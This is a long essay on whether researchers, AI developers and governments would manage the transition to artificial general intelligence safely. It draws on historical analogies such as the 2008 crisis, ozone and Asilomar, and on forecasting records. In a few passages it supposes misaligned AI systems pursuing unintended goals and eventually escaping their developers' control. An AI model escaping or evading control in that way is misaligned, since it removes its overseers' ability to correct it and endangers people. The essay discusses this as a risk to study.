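# Why expert communities and authorities may fail to manage the AGI transition safely

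## What would it mean for experts and authorities to fail?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. The founding charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it by performance at "most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. The same review lists a stricter standard, which requires systems to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. It also lists a narrower one based on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems.

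The AGI transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting human work to being able to do most of it, including AI research. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) defines it in economic terms, as the interval from when AGI first becomes relevant as a substitute for labour to when it can replace, and eventually does replace, almost all of it. The paper tracks what the systems can do separately from how far firms have adopted them. This distinction matters because someone who watches employment figures will date the start of the transition later than someone who watches what AI does inside the companies that build it.

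People who worry about the AGI transition mostly have two dangers in mind. Developers may build "misaligned" systems, which pursue goals nobody intended, and be unable to stop them. Or operators may use systems that obey them to kill a great many people or seize power. Experts disagree about how likely either danger is. Whether the people in charge would cope is a separate question with its own literature.

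Three groups make most of the decisions. Researchers choose what to work on and what to warn about. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time, choose what to build, how long to test it and when to release it. Governments choose what the law allows. International bodies mostly advise. Two recent panels on AI, for example, cannot order developers to do anything. One, convened by former presidents of the UN General Assembly, released a report on governing the transition in May 2025, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). The other is a scientific panel that the United Nations has since set up, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It published a preliminary report before a meeting of governments in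 Geneva in July 2026.

### What safe management would require

To manage the transition safely, these people would have to notice the danger, agree on measures, pay for them, and enforce them in time.

Problems are hard to notice because AI companies hold much of the evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers across the world agree, says that policymakers need scientists' help, and that scientists also need policymakers to set up reporting from frontier developers, which would give researchers evidence to study.

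Agreement is needed among companies and probably among countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. Its *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) lists a difficult global coordination problem among the likely features of AGI, along with unpredictable timing and the need for a lot of careful work in advance. Companies also have to accept later products and lost revenue, and politicians have to spend effort on a harm that no voter has yet suffered.

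AI capabilities are growing faster than the evidence about their risks, which makes it hard for governments to decide when to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government may entrench measures that don't work if it acts early, but if it waits for conclusive data, the data may come too late to be useful.

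The geographer Jared Diamond described a similar sequence for societies in general in *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003). A group may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it has arrived, fail to try to solve it, or try and not succeed. Diamond thought the failure to try was perhaps the most common, and he found it the most surprising. His list is useful here mainly because it shows that success at one stage does not prevent failure at a later one. Decision-makers who notice a problem and agree on what to do still fail if the money or the enforcement never comes.

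"Failure" here means handling a danger badly, whatever the outcome. A developer may be reckless and avoid disaster by luck, or be careful and still meet a problem that nobody could have solved.

### The question of 2013 and the argument for hope

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, asked whether one could trust the world's elite decision-makers to handle the creation of human-level AI well without the kind of special efforts that Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, thought necessary. He had four reasons for concern. Otherwise smart people said unreasonable things about AI safety. Many people who had believed AI would arrive soon hadn't taken safety very seriously. Elites had mishandled other important matters, including the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. And AI might arrive rather suddenly, leaving little time to prepare.

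He then set out the best case he could for the other side. Its structure came from Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, who did not necessarily endorse the details, and Muehlhauser did not endorse the argument either. It runs:

1. Visible signals will probably precede AI.
2. Decision-makers who see such signals will probably take safety measures.
3. If they take safety measures, they will get through the creation of AI just fine.

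Muehlhauser drew on the record of AI research up to then to argue that there would be visible signals before AI arrived. New ideas had often taken years of tweaking before they worked, and performance in vision, speech and games had mostly risen along smooth curves. He argued that tests of the form "human-level performance at X" would become more frequent as AI approached, that researchers could chart progress towards recursive self-improvement, and that if AI succeeded, the researchers of the day would probably understand why. *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser's collection of opinions on the question, quotes the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who also expected it to become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that broadly human-level AI was coming. Muehlhauser still put the chance of no visible signals above 10%. Even if there are signals that every researcher in a company can recognise,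 government ministers may not understand them.

The claim that signals will lead to safety measures rests on precedent and self-interest. Governments had already acted on the risk of asteroid impacts and spent large sums on climate change, and information spreads more easily than it used to. Above all, decision-makers who let AI go wrong may die as a result, so even selfish ones have a reason to be careful that they mostly lack with climate change. The MIRI researcher Anna Salamon made this point in a reply that Muehlhauser also collected, saying that if AI kills everyone, "there's nobody who profits." Diamond gives a parallel from the Netherlands, where rich and poor live together below sea level and would drown together if the dikes broke. His Dutch colleagues gave this as the reason why a larger share of people belong to environmental organisations there than in any other country. A more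 recent essay, *Have we already lost?*, suggests more cautiously that no major actor would knowingly launch a misaligned superintelligence out of spite or malice, though some may have incentives to run risks that others would find unacceptable.

Muehlhauser answered that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning. The economist James Miller went further and argued that the prospect of everyone dying can make private investors less careful. He imagined a bet on a racehorse with poor odds, where the world ends if the horse loses. The bettor stakes everything on it, because losing would make the money worthless anyway. Another economist, Robin Hanson, replied that Miller's assumptions were extreme and unlikely but, as Muehlhauser noted, did not explain why. Miller's example still exposes a gap in the argument from self-interest. People who fear dying have a reason to want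 safe AI, but they may accept a large risk for the prize, or doubt that holding back would save them.

The remaining claim is that the measures would suffice. Muehlhauser thought they probably would not, but he suggested some reasons they might. Leaders can find good expert advice by crude rules, such as asking Nobel laureates. The easiest AI designs to build may be ones whose tendency to act is easy to adjust. Early AI systems can help solve the safety problems of later ones, and arms races are not insurmountable. Christiano argued in more detail. He expected that people would meet each control problem after dealing with a slightly easier one at slightly lower stakes, and that ordinary business incentives would keep control from lagging far behind, since a system nobody can control has little commercial use. The cryptographer Wei Dai feared a bad outcome even in a fairly optimistic scenario,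 with steady progress in AI and apparent progress in controlling it. He thought some system would probably escape control eventually, and that if elites tried at the last minute to slow AI development, they would likely be too late. The disagreement between Christiano and Dai depends on whether the last and hardest control problem resembles the earlier ones.

He admitted that the argument, as stated, was not deductively valid, and each "probably" in it weakens the support for its conclusion. If the chance of visible signals is 90%, which is Muehlhauser's ceiling, and we assume for illustration an 80% chance of measures given signals and an 80% chance that the measures suffice, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%. This is a floor on the chance that things go well, since they may also go well in other ways, for instance if the danger was small all along.

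Muehlhauser's own answer to his question was "probably not", with the rider that it deserved more investigation.

### Hockey helmets

People may see a danger and still fail to act on it. The economist Thomas Schelling used ice hockey as an example. In the 1950s and 1960s, players were often badly hurt because they didn't wear helmets, and everyone knew the danger, according to EconPort's *Why do hockey players support helmet rules*, a university teaching page. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* opens with a 1969 passage from *Newsweek*, written after a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins. According to the passage, players would not choose individually to wear helmets because some were vain, some feared ridicule, and many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Yet when players vote in secret ballots, they almost always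 favour a rule that makes helmets compulsory, according to a 2005 column in the Taipei Times.

EconPort's *Hockey Helmet Rules Game* turns this into a choice for two teams. Going bareheaded improves a team's odds of winning and raises its risk of injury, and both teams care more about the odds. Each team then ranks the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Rivals wear helmets | Rivals go bareheaded |
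|---|---|---|
| **Own team wears helmets** | Second best: even odds, safe heads | Worst: poorer odds, safe heads |
| **Own team goes bareheaded** | Best: better odds, some injuries | Third best: even odds, some injuries |

Each team prefers to play without helmets, whatever the other team does. So both teams play without them and get their third choice, when both could have had their second if both had worn helmets.

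Three terms that recur in debates about AI describe parts of this game. An externality is a harm that a decision causes to people other than the decision-maker. For example, a team that takes its helmets off worsens the other team's chances. A collective action problem is a situation in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose the teams now choose how much padding to wear, rather than just whether to wear helmets. One team sheds a little, its rival matches that and sheds a little more, and so on. This is a race to the bottom, a competition in which each party lowers its safety standards because its rivals may do so.

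An AI company that cuts a month from its safety testing puts the same kind of pressure on its rivals, but the externality is much larger. A hockey player mainly risks injuring himself, whereas a dangerous AI system could harm people who have no part in the contest. These include the 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI, according to an estimate cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

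Hockey did get out of the trap. Wise and Scott, who modelled the change as a mixture of peer influence and an outside mandate, describe helmet use in the National Hockey League going from virtually nil in the mid-1960s to almost universal. But a sensible measure can still fall short, either by taking effect slowly or by encouraging riskier behaviour. According to Knowledge Problem's *Moral Hazard And Protective Gear*, the league's rule exempted existing players, so it could take full effect only when the last of them retired. The same blog post suggests, based on casual observation and penalty statistics, that players grew rougher once they had helmets on.

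### Four explanations of inaction

If repeated warnings about AI lead to little action, there are at least four possible explanations. The remedy for one may be useless against another, so it helps to know what evidence would tell them apart.

Perhaps the decision-makers do not foresee the danger. MIRI suspected that something like this happened before the 2008 crisis, when several key figures seem to have been overconfident and to have neglected unlikely disasters. If so, the decision-makers' private opinions should match their public conduct. They would be as relaxed in internal memos as in speeches, and they would vote against the helmet rule in a secret ballot. Better information should then change what they do, even if their incentives stayed the same.

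Failure caused by competition leaves different evidence. People who foresee the danger but expect to lose ground to rivals if they hold back will want a rule that binds everyone and will decline to go first. They should also be more cautious when they are well ahead and less cautious when a competitor closes in. Miller described two militaries in this position, each choosing whether to build superhuman AI slowly or quickly, and each tempted to hurry whatever the other does. AI companies don't hold secret ballots, so the closest substitutes are anonymous staff surveys, internal documents that surface in court, and offers to slow down if others do, which become informative once the others have slowed down. Public support for regulation is weaker evidence, because a company can praise a law that it expects no legislature to pass, or one that would mostly burden smaller rivals.

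Experts and authorities may also fail because no institution has the duty or the power to act. MIRI noted that before 2008 some risks fell outside every agency's remit, which may have encouraged an attitude of "that's not my job". In the hockey example, the players want a helmet rule but no league exists to pass it. If this explanation is right, we would expect officials to agree that the danger is serious but name some other body as responsible. We would also expect quick action once a legislature gives somebody a mandate, even if beliefs and rivalries stay the same. This problem often occurs alongside competition, since a league that can penalize players for not wearing helmets is what solves the helmet problem. But a gap in responsibility can produce inaction even where nobody is competing.

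Finally, the decision-makers may have examined the danger and reasonably judged it small, in which case their inaction is not a failure. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) describes a similar view, that the harms of AI are serious but manageable with audits, incentives and law, and proposes a test for it. If audits, adversarial testing and incident reporting reliably reduce harm, ordinary governance is working; if events overwhelm those tools within months, that is evidence against the view. (The paper itself accepts the view for most uses of AI but calls for much stronger precautions in extreme ones.) A year after his original question, Muehlhauser still allowed for a benign answer. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), he wrote that the study of AI risk might be where research on ozone-destroying chemicals was in 1980, shortly before the problem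 proved easier than pessimists had feared, or where climate science was in 1975.

A secret ballot cannot distinguish voters who have good reason to be calm about a risk from voters who have overlooked it, because both vote against the rule. Telling them apart requires a record that they examined the risk, including an estimate with reasons, a statement of what would change that estimate, and a change in conduct when that happens.

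Even so, the categories overlap, because incentives affect beliefs as well as behaviour. Diamond describes polls taken in a valley below a high dam. Fear of the dam bursting rises as the pollsters get closer to it, then falls to zero within the last few miles, among the people who would certainly drown. He attributes this to denial. An executive under strong competitive pressure not to slow down may similarly come to believe sincerely that there is no need to, and will report that belief even in an anonymous survey. The best available check is to compare such people with others who have the same information but nothing to lose by being alarmed, such as former employees who have sold their shares. If estimates of danger differ mainly according to who has a stake, competition is probably influencing them more than the evidence is.

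## How did experts and authorities handle comparable dangers?

Anyone who picks historical examples freely can find some to support either optimism or pessimism about AGI. In 2013 MIRI tried to be more careful. It asked a researcher, Jonah Sinick, how policymakers had handled past events that resembled the invention of AGI, and it promised in advance to publish the whole email exchange. They settled on six features that would make a past case a useful analogy:

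1. The danger arrives at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world has very little experience with it.
3. A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
4. Preparing for it may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policymakers have strong personal incentives to solve it.
6. A bad outcome would be a global disaster, and a good one would benefit people worldwide.

Several popular comparisons did badly on these tests. Climate change fails the fifth test because it mostly harms poor people in poor countries. The damage from solar storms to power grids seemed too small, at $30 billion a year on the highest estimate, compared with the roughly $13 trillion that the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans. Smallpox had been around for millennia before anyone set out to eradicate it.

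The 2008 financial crisis was a better comparison, and Sinick called the decisions that led to it "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policymakers will deal with AI risk successfully. His evidence was thin, as he and MIRI both admitted. He had read one book on the crisis, by a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He looked at the ozone layer and the Cuban missile crisis even more briefly, and only listed genetic engineering and pandemics as cases to study later. The historical record on all five is good enough to support a closer study than his.

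### The 2008 financial crisis

In April 1998 Brooksley Born, who ran the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a small US agency, asked other senior regulators whether the government was watching over-the-counter derivatives closely enough. These are private contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults. Firms use them to insure against losses and to gamble.

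*How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, from the watchdog group POGO, quotes at length from notes taken at the meeting. Nobody knows who took them or how exact they are. According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin said that the financial community was "petrified", and Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, worried that the trade would move to London. Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* repeats a report that Lawrence Summers, another Treasury official, had telephoned Born that year with 13 bankers in his office, who were predicting the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead.

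On 7 May 1998, Brooksley Born, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, went ahead with a review of over-the-counter derivatives. *Lessons Learned?*, a case study of the episode, reports that her agency invited comments on whether the existing rules still suited a market with a face value of $29 trillion. The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chair Alan Greenspan and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission announced their "grave concerns" about her questions.

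That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had made enormous bets with borrowed money and derivatives, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve had to organise a private rescue of $3.6 billion. This visible warning did not lead to safety measures. POGO recounts that the next month Congress barred Born's agency from acting for six months, and that in 2000 it passed a law shielding these derivatives from almost all oversight. The face value of the market grew from $95 trillion at the end of that year to $673 trillion in June 2008. Congress was still debating the first comprehensive rules twelve years after Born's questions, according to Gensler (2010), *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*.

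People drew the wrong lesson from the near miss. Greenspan took it as proof that the system was resilient, according to *Deregulation Redux*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. A lawyer for Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in 2008, told the commission that hedge funds had expected the Federal Reserve to save Lehman because of what it did in 1998.

At least some officials could see the danger of derivatives, and some of them thought they could not overcome the opposition to regulation. Summers told the inquiry that nobody could necessarily have foreseen the risks years ahead. Rubin, however, said that he had not opposed regulating derivatives but that the industry's opposition was insurmountable. In 1998, a White House adviser, Sarah Rosen, had written that the Treasury's case sounded like a wish to protect traders from regulation. She added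 that even Greenspan had recently noted that these contracts had never been through a falling market.

Pay also encouraged risk-taking before the 2008 financial crisis. Wall Street's investment banks had once been partnerships whose partners were personally liable for losses. After selling shares to the public, the banks were betting other people's money, and they paid staff with bonuses and stock options that brought large gains in good years and cost the holder little in bad ones. Each bank felt pressure to match its rivals' pay, much as hockey players go without helmets because their opponents do. Sandy Weill, who had run Citigroup, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that executives reasoned, "this one's doing it, so how can I not do it", because their best people would otherwise leave.

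Sinick suspected that nobody had been responsible for some risks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission accepted that there were gaps, but it put more weight on regulators' failure to use the powers they had. For instance, only the Federal Reserve could have set standards for mortgage lending, and it did not. The Commission also described "a race to the weakest supervisor", because financial firms could choose between regulators, some of which were funded by fees from the firms they supervised.

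Four commissioners dissented from the inquiry's report, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Get The Report* page. Born herself served on the commission, so its verdict on derivatives doesn't independently confirm her warning. The collapse of house prices set off the crisis, and derivatives magnified the losses.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's most relevant finding for AI may be that, before 2008, many people believed "instincts for self-preservation" would keep big financial firms from taking fatal risks. The argument for hope relies on a similar belief about AI. But bankers could ruin a firm and stay rich. Rubin, for example, earned more than $115 million at Citigroup after leaving the Treasury, and taxpayers then put $45 billion into the bank. Nobody profits from extinction, so the crisis is only weak evidence against the belief about AI.

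### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the ozone layer and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, which causes more skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that this was pure speculation. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

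American consumers acted before their government did, cutting their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most uses of CFCs in the sprays, but European governments refused to do the same. According to Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Britain's government was influenced by the country's own big CFC producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. Progress stopped in the early 1980s, when new scientific reports put the likely loss of ozone at 2–4%, far below earlier estimates, and Ronald Reagan's administration had little interest in new rules.

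In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs. By 2012, 197 countries had ratified it, according to UNEP's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2012). The treaty came 13 years after the first warning, but only 28 months after the hole was reported. Governments signed it while scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs had caused the hole, and aircraft measurements supplied strong evidence only afterwards.

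The American position on the Montreal Protocol was in doubt until late in the negotiations. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) uses declassified papers to follow the fight in Reagan's cabinet, where the Interior Department and the budget office tried to weaken the treaty. Reagan's own economic advisers were sceptical at first but calculated that the benefits of a freeze and a 20% cut in CFCs outweighed the costs by about 100 to 1. On 18 June 1987 Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he approved every option the State Department and the EPA wanted. It is still unclear what changed his mind. The economists' figures probably helped, as did lobbying by George Shultz, his secretary of state, and the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the treaty's conservative opponents that month.

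The EPA's estimates, which Sunstein reproduces, explain why the United States was willing to lead. They are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only the United States:

| | United States acts alone | Everyone joins |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits** | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| **Costs** | 21 | 21 |
| **Net benefits** | 1,352 | 3,554 |

On these numbers, the country stood to gain from acting even if no other country did. Other countries had less to gain. The treaty offered money to poor countries and threatened trade sanctions against countries that did not comply.

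The claim that ozone was an easy problem because there were cheap substitutes and few producers is half right about the substitutes. Dialogue Earth argues that technology came first, since DuPont had identified a leading alternative by 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. But *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, because customers would not pay more while CFCs were on sale. The company expected the substitutes to cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs. Buyers could afford that because the gas is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. The higher price also appealed to DuPont, which was making little money on CFCs and expected higher margins on chemicals that few rivals could make. The substitutes therefore cost society little despite their high price per kilogram, but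 a market for them existed only once governments had promised to restrict CFCs.

CFCs had few major producers, fewer than half a dozen by Maxwell and Briscoe's count, but these same companies had resisted controls for a decade, and their small number made lobbying easier too. Then in 1986 DuPont concluded that strict American rules were coming anyway and that global limits would suit it better. Even then it moved in steps. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that in March 1988 DuPont's chairman turned down a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, and that three weeks later the company announced it would stop. In between, a scientific panel had found ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere.

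### The Cuban missile crisis

John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected in August 1962 that the Soviet Union was about to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, but in September the US intelligence agencies jointly judged this unlikely. A spy plane photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and President Kennedy learned of them two days later. His military chiefs favoured air strikes, but he chose a naval blockade. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and secretly to remove American missiles from Turkey.

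Of the five cases, the Cuban Missile Crisis is the best test of whether fear of death makes leaders careful, because Kennedy and Khrushchev both stood to lose their countries and quite possibly their lives. Once the danger was obvious, they looked hard for a way out and found one in less than two weeks. But fear had not kept them out of the crisis, and they never had full control of it. On 27 October 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American plane over Cuba without Moscow's approval. The same day, the US Navy dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

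Sinick thought policymakers had made many poor decisions before and during the Cuban Missile Crisis. He argued that even if the chance of all-out nuclear war was only 1%, the way they ran that risk counts against trusting elites with AI. MIRI warned readers not to take this guess too seriously without more research. The reasoning still seems right, because a lucky outcome doesn't excuse reckless decisions. The United States and the Soviet Union did learn from the crisis, and in 1963 they set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground.

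### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack heard that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest work with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could restart, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much American research, began requiring such precautions from its grantees in 1976.

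Experts warned about the dangers of their own work before it had hurt anybody, and binding rules followed within two years of their public letter. The experts gave up some months of research in a competitive field, though they had a selfish reason to do so, since politicians might have imposed something harsher. The rules did not bind private companies, and the conference left biological weapons off its agenda.

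It is hard to say how much danger the precautions averted. Later experience suggested that the feared accidents were much less likely than Berg's group had thought, and the authorities relaxed the rules. Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to pause, but not that they would do so for years or with a lot of money at stake.

### The first months of COVID-19

By the end of December 2019 doctors in Wuhan were warning each other about a pneumonia that resembled SARS, the disease behind a deadly outbreak in 2003. The police reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for spreading rumours. Chinese officials confirmed on 20 January 2020 that the virus was passing between people, and they sealed off Wuhan three days later. On 30 January the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, its highest level of alert.

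Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December. The United States restricted travel from China at the end of January but did not declare a national emergency until 13 March. Britain told people to stay at home on 23 March. Both governments had known about the virus for more than two months by then.

Leaders had reasons to delay Covid lockdowns. Nobody yet knew how deadly the virus was, and the 2009 swine flu pandemic had been milder than many people feared. Closing shops and schools would do immediate and visible harm, and voters seldom reward politicians for preventing a disaster. Leaders were also at some personal risk from the virus, but this does not seem to have made them act sooner. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, was in intensive care two weeks after he announced the lockdown.

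### How the cases compare

In the table below, the scores for 2008 translate Sinick's own comments, and the others are rougher judgements based on the history above.

| Criterion | 2008 crisis | Ozone | Cuba | Recombinant DNA | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Unpredictable timing** | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| **2. Little experience** | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
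| **3. Global coordination** | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| **4. Long preparation** | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| **5. Personal incentives** | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| **6. Global stakes** | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

Ozone and COVID-19 resemble AGI most closely on these criteria, with four "yes" scores each, but they turned out very differently. So a case can closely resemble AGI and still tell us little about how well people will cope. The criteria leave out how much it costs to act and who pays, which seems to have mattered a great deal.

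In the two clearest successes, ozone and recombinant DNA, acting required little sacrifice compared with the feared harm, and the people who had to change their behaviour could benefit. DuPont got a better market, and the biologists kept control of their field. Someone could also enforce a rule. Congress had authorised the EPA to regulate CFCs in 1977, a decade before the treaty, and the State Department warned that without an agreement the courts would force the agency to restrict American industry alone. By contrast, Congress took away the power of Born's agency just as she tried to use it.

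Only a handful of companies can train frontier models, just as only a few made most CFCs, so a regulator would have few firms to watch. A rule that demanded strong safeguards could also reward the developers best at building them, much as the Montreal Protocol rewarded DuPont. But DuPont was giving up a product that made little money, whereas frontier models are AI companies' core business. AI developers also have no proven substitute that offers everything customers want from AGI without the danger.

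The worst AI risks may also differ from ozone depletion in how the harm adds up. Every tonne of CFCs kept out of the air saved some ozone, which is why the United States gained by acting alone. But if a single uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, the outcome depends on the least careful developer, and a company that slows down by itself may reduce the risk very little. In that respect AI is closer to the Cuban missile crisis, where one side's caution would not have helped much if the other had fired.

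### How much can analogies tell us?

Knowing how these stories ended affects which ones historians choose and how they tell them. Born looks prescient because a crisis came. Other officials have surely given equally confident warnings that turned out to be wrong, but few people write case studies about them. Historians can also miss successes, because a danger that somebody quietly prevented leaves little to study. People still argue about whether repairing the world's computers before the year 2000 prevented a disaster or wasted a lot of money.

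Five cases are also very few. Suppose we count ozone and recombinant DNA as handled well and the other three as handled badly. If the five were a random sample, and we began by treating every success rate as equally likely, there would be a 90% chance that the true rate was between about 15% and 73%. They aren't a random sample, so the uncertainty is even greater.

Finally, none of these dangers involved a technology that speeds up its own development. DuPont's scientists expected CFC production to grow by several per cent a year, so a wasted year in the 1980s did limited extra damage. A virus is a closer match, because infections can double every few days early in an outbreak, and a few weeks of hesitation can do much more harm. Unlike a virus, however, AI systems could do research. If they take over much of the work of building their successors, the time for a response could shrink while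 officials are still debating it. AI could also speed up safety work, as assumed in the argument for hope, and past cases don't show which effect would be larger.

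## Do the experts see far enough ahead?

The argument for hope starts from the claim that visible signals will precede AGI, but signals only help if somebody reads them correctly. Researchers have spent years collecting numerical forecasts from experts and comparing them with what happened. Most experts expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. It is much harder to tell whether they are also wrong about the danger.

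### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either specialists in a relevant field or "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political events. They answered 172 questions, and outcomes are now known for 38. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI systems actually achieved, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

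| Test | What it measures | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MATH** | Competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| **MMLU** | Multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| **QuALITY** | Understanding of long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| **Mathematical Olympiad** | Gold-medal performance in the leading contest for school pupils, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

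These are bad misses, but they shouldn't count as four separate ones, because better language models raised all the scores. Anyone who failed to foresee that improvement was likely to do badly on every row.

General pessimism about technology doesn't explain the errors, because the same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

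Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. FRI points out that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule, so an official could have done about as well by extending the trend as by convening a panel.

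An older set of forecasts shows a similar pattern. In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers, according to Open Philanthropy (2023). *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that the forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. About 70% of the final predictions were better than a forecast made in total ignorance, but the average score across all of them was well below the Metaculus average for questions of that type.

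Since June 2025, FRI has run a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), so their answers are more considered than those in most polls.

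In late 2025 LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

That apparent five-year error rests on a set of only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to an unsigned note under the post. The median expert's forecast for 2026, 14%, is about two problems, so it was off by about three. Earlier models had together solved three of the problems, according to the note, but none had solved more than one. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives an even higher score for the end of 2025, 53%. The problems on the test change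 over time, so scores from different sets may not be comparable.

A better test came in spring 2026, when LEAP asked about the "80% time horizon". METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, defines this as the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, a model from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that more than seven months of the year remained. About 84% of the rise the median expert had expected by the end of December had therefore happened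 by early May.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI researchers did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies, who had the most to gain from being believed, came closest and were only slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. This result counts against dismissing company forecasts as marketing.

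Todd has a stake in this conclusion, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he also reports his own mistakes. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026.

### Do benchmarks exaggerate progress?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the experts were right about AI's economic effects, which matter more than benchmark scores. Benchmarks are simulated tests, and developers have an incentive to train for the ones that customers watch. Todd and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't have large effects on economic output or employment by October 2026.

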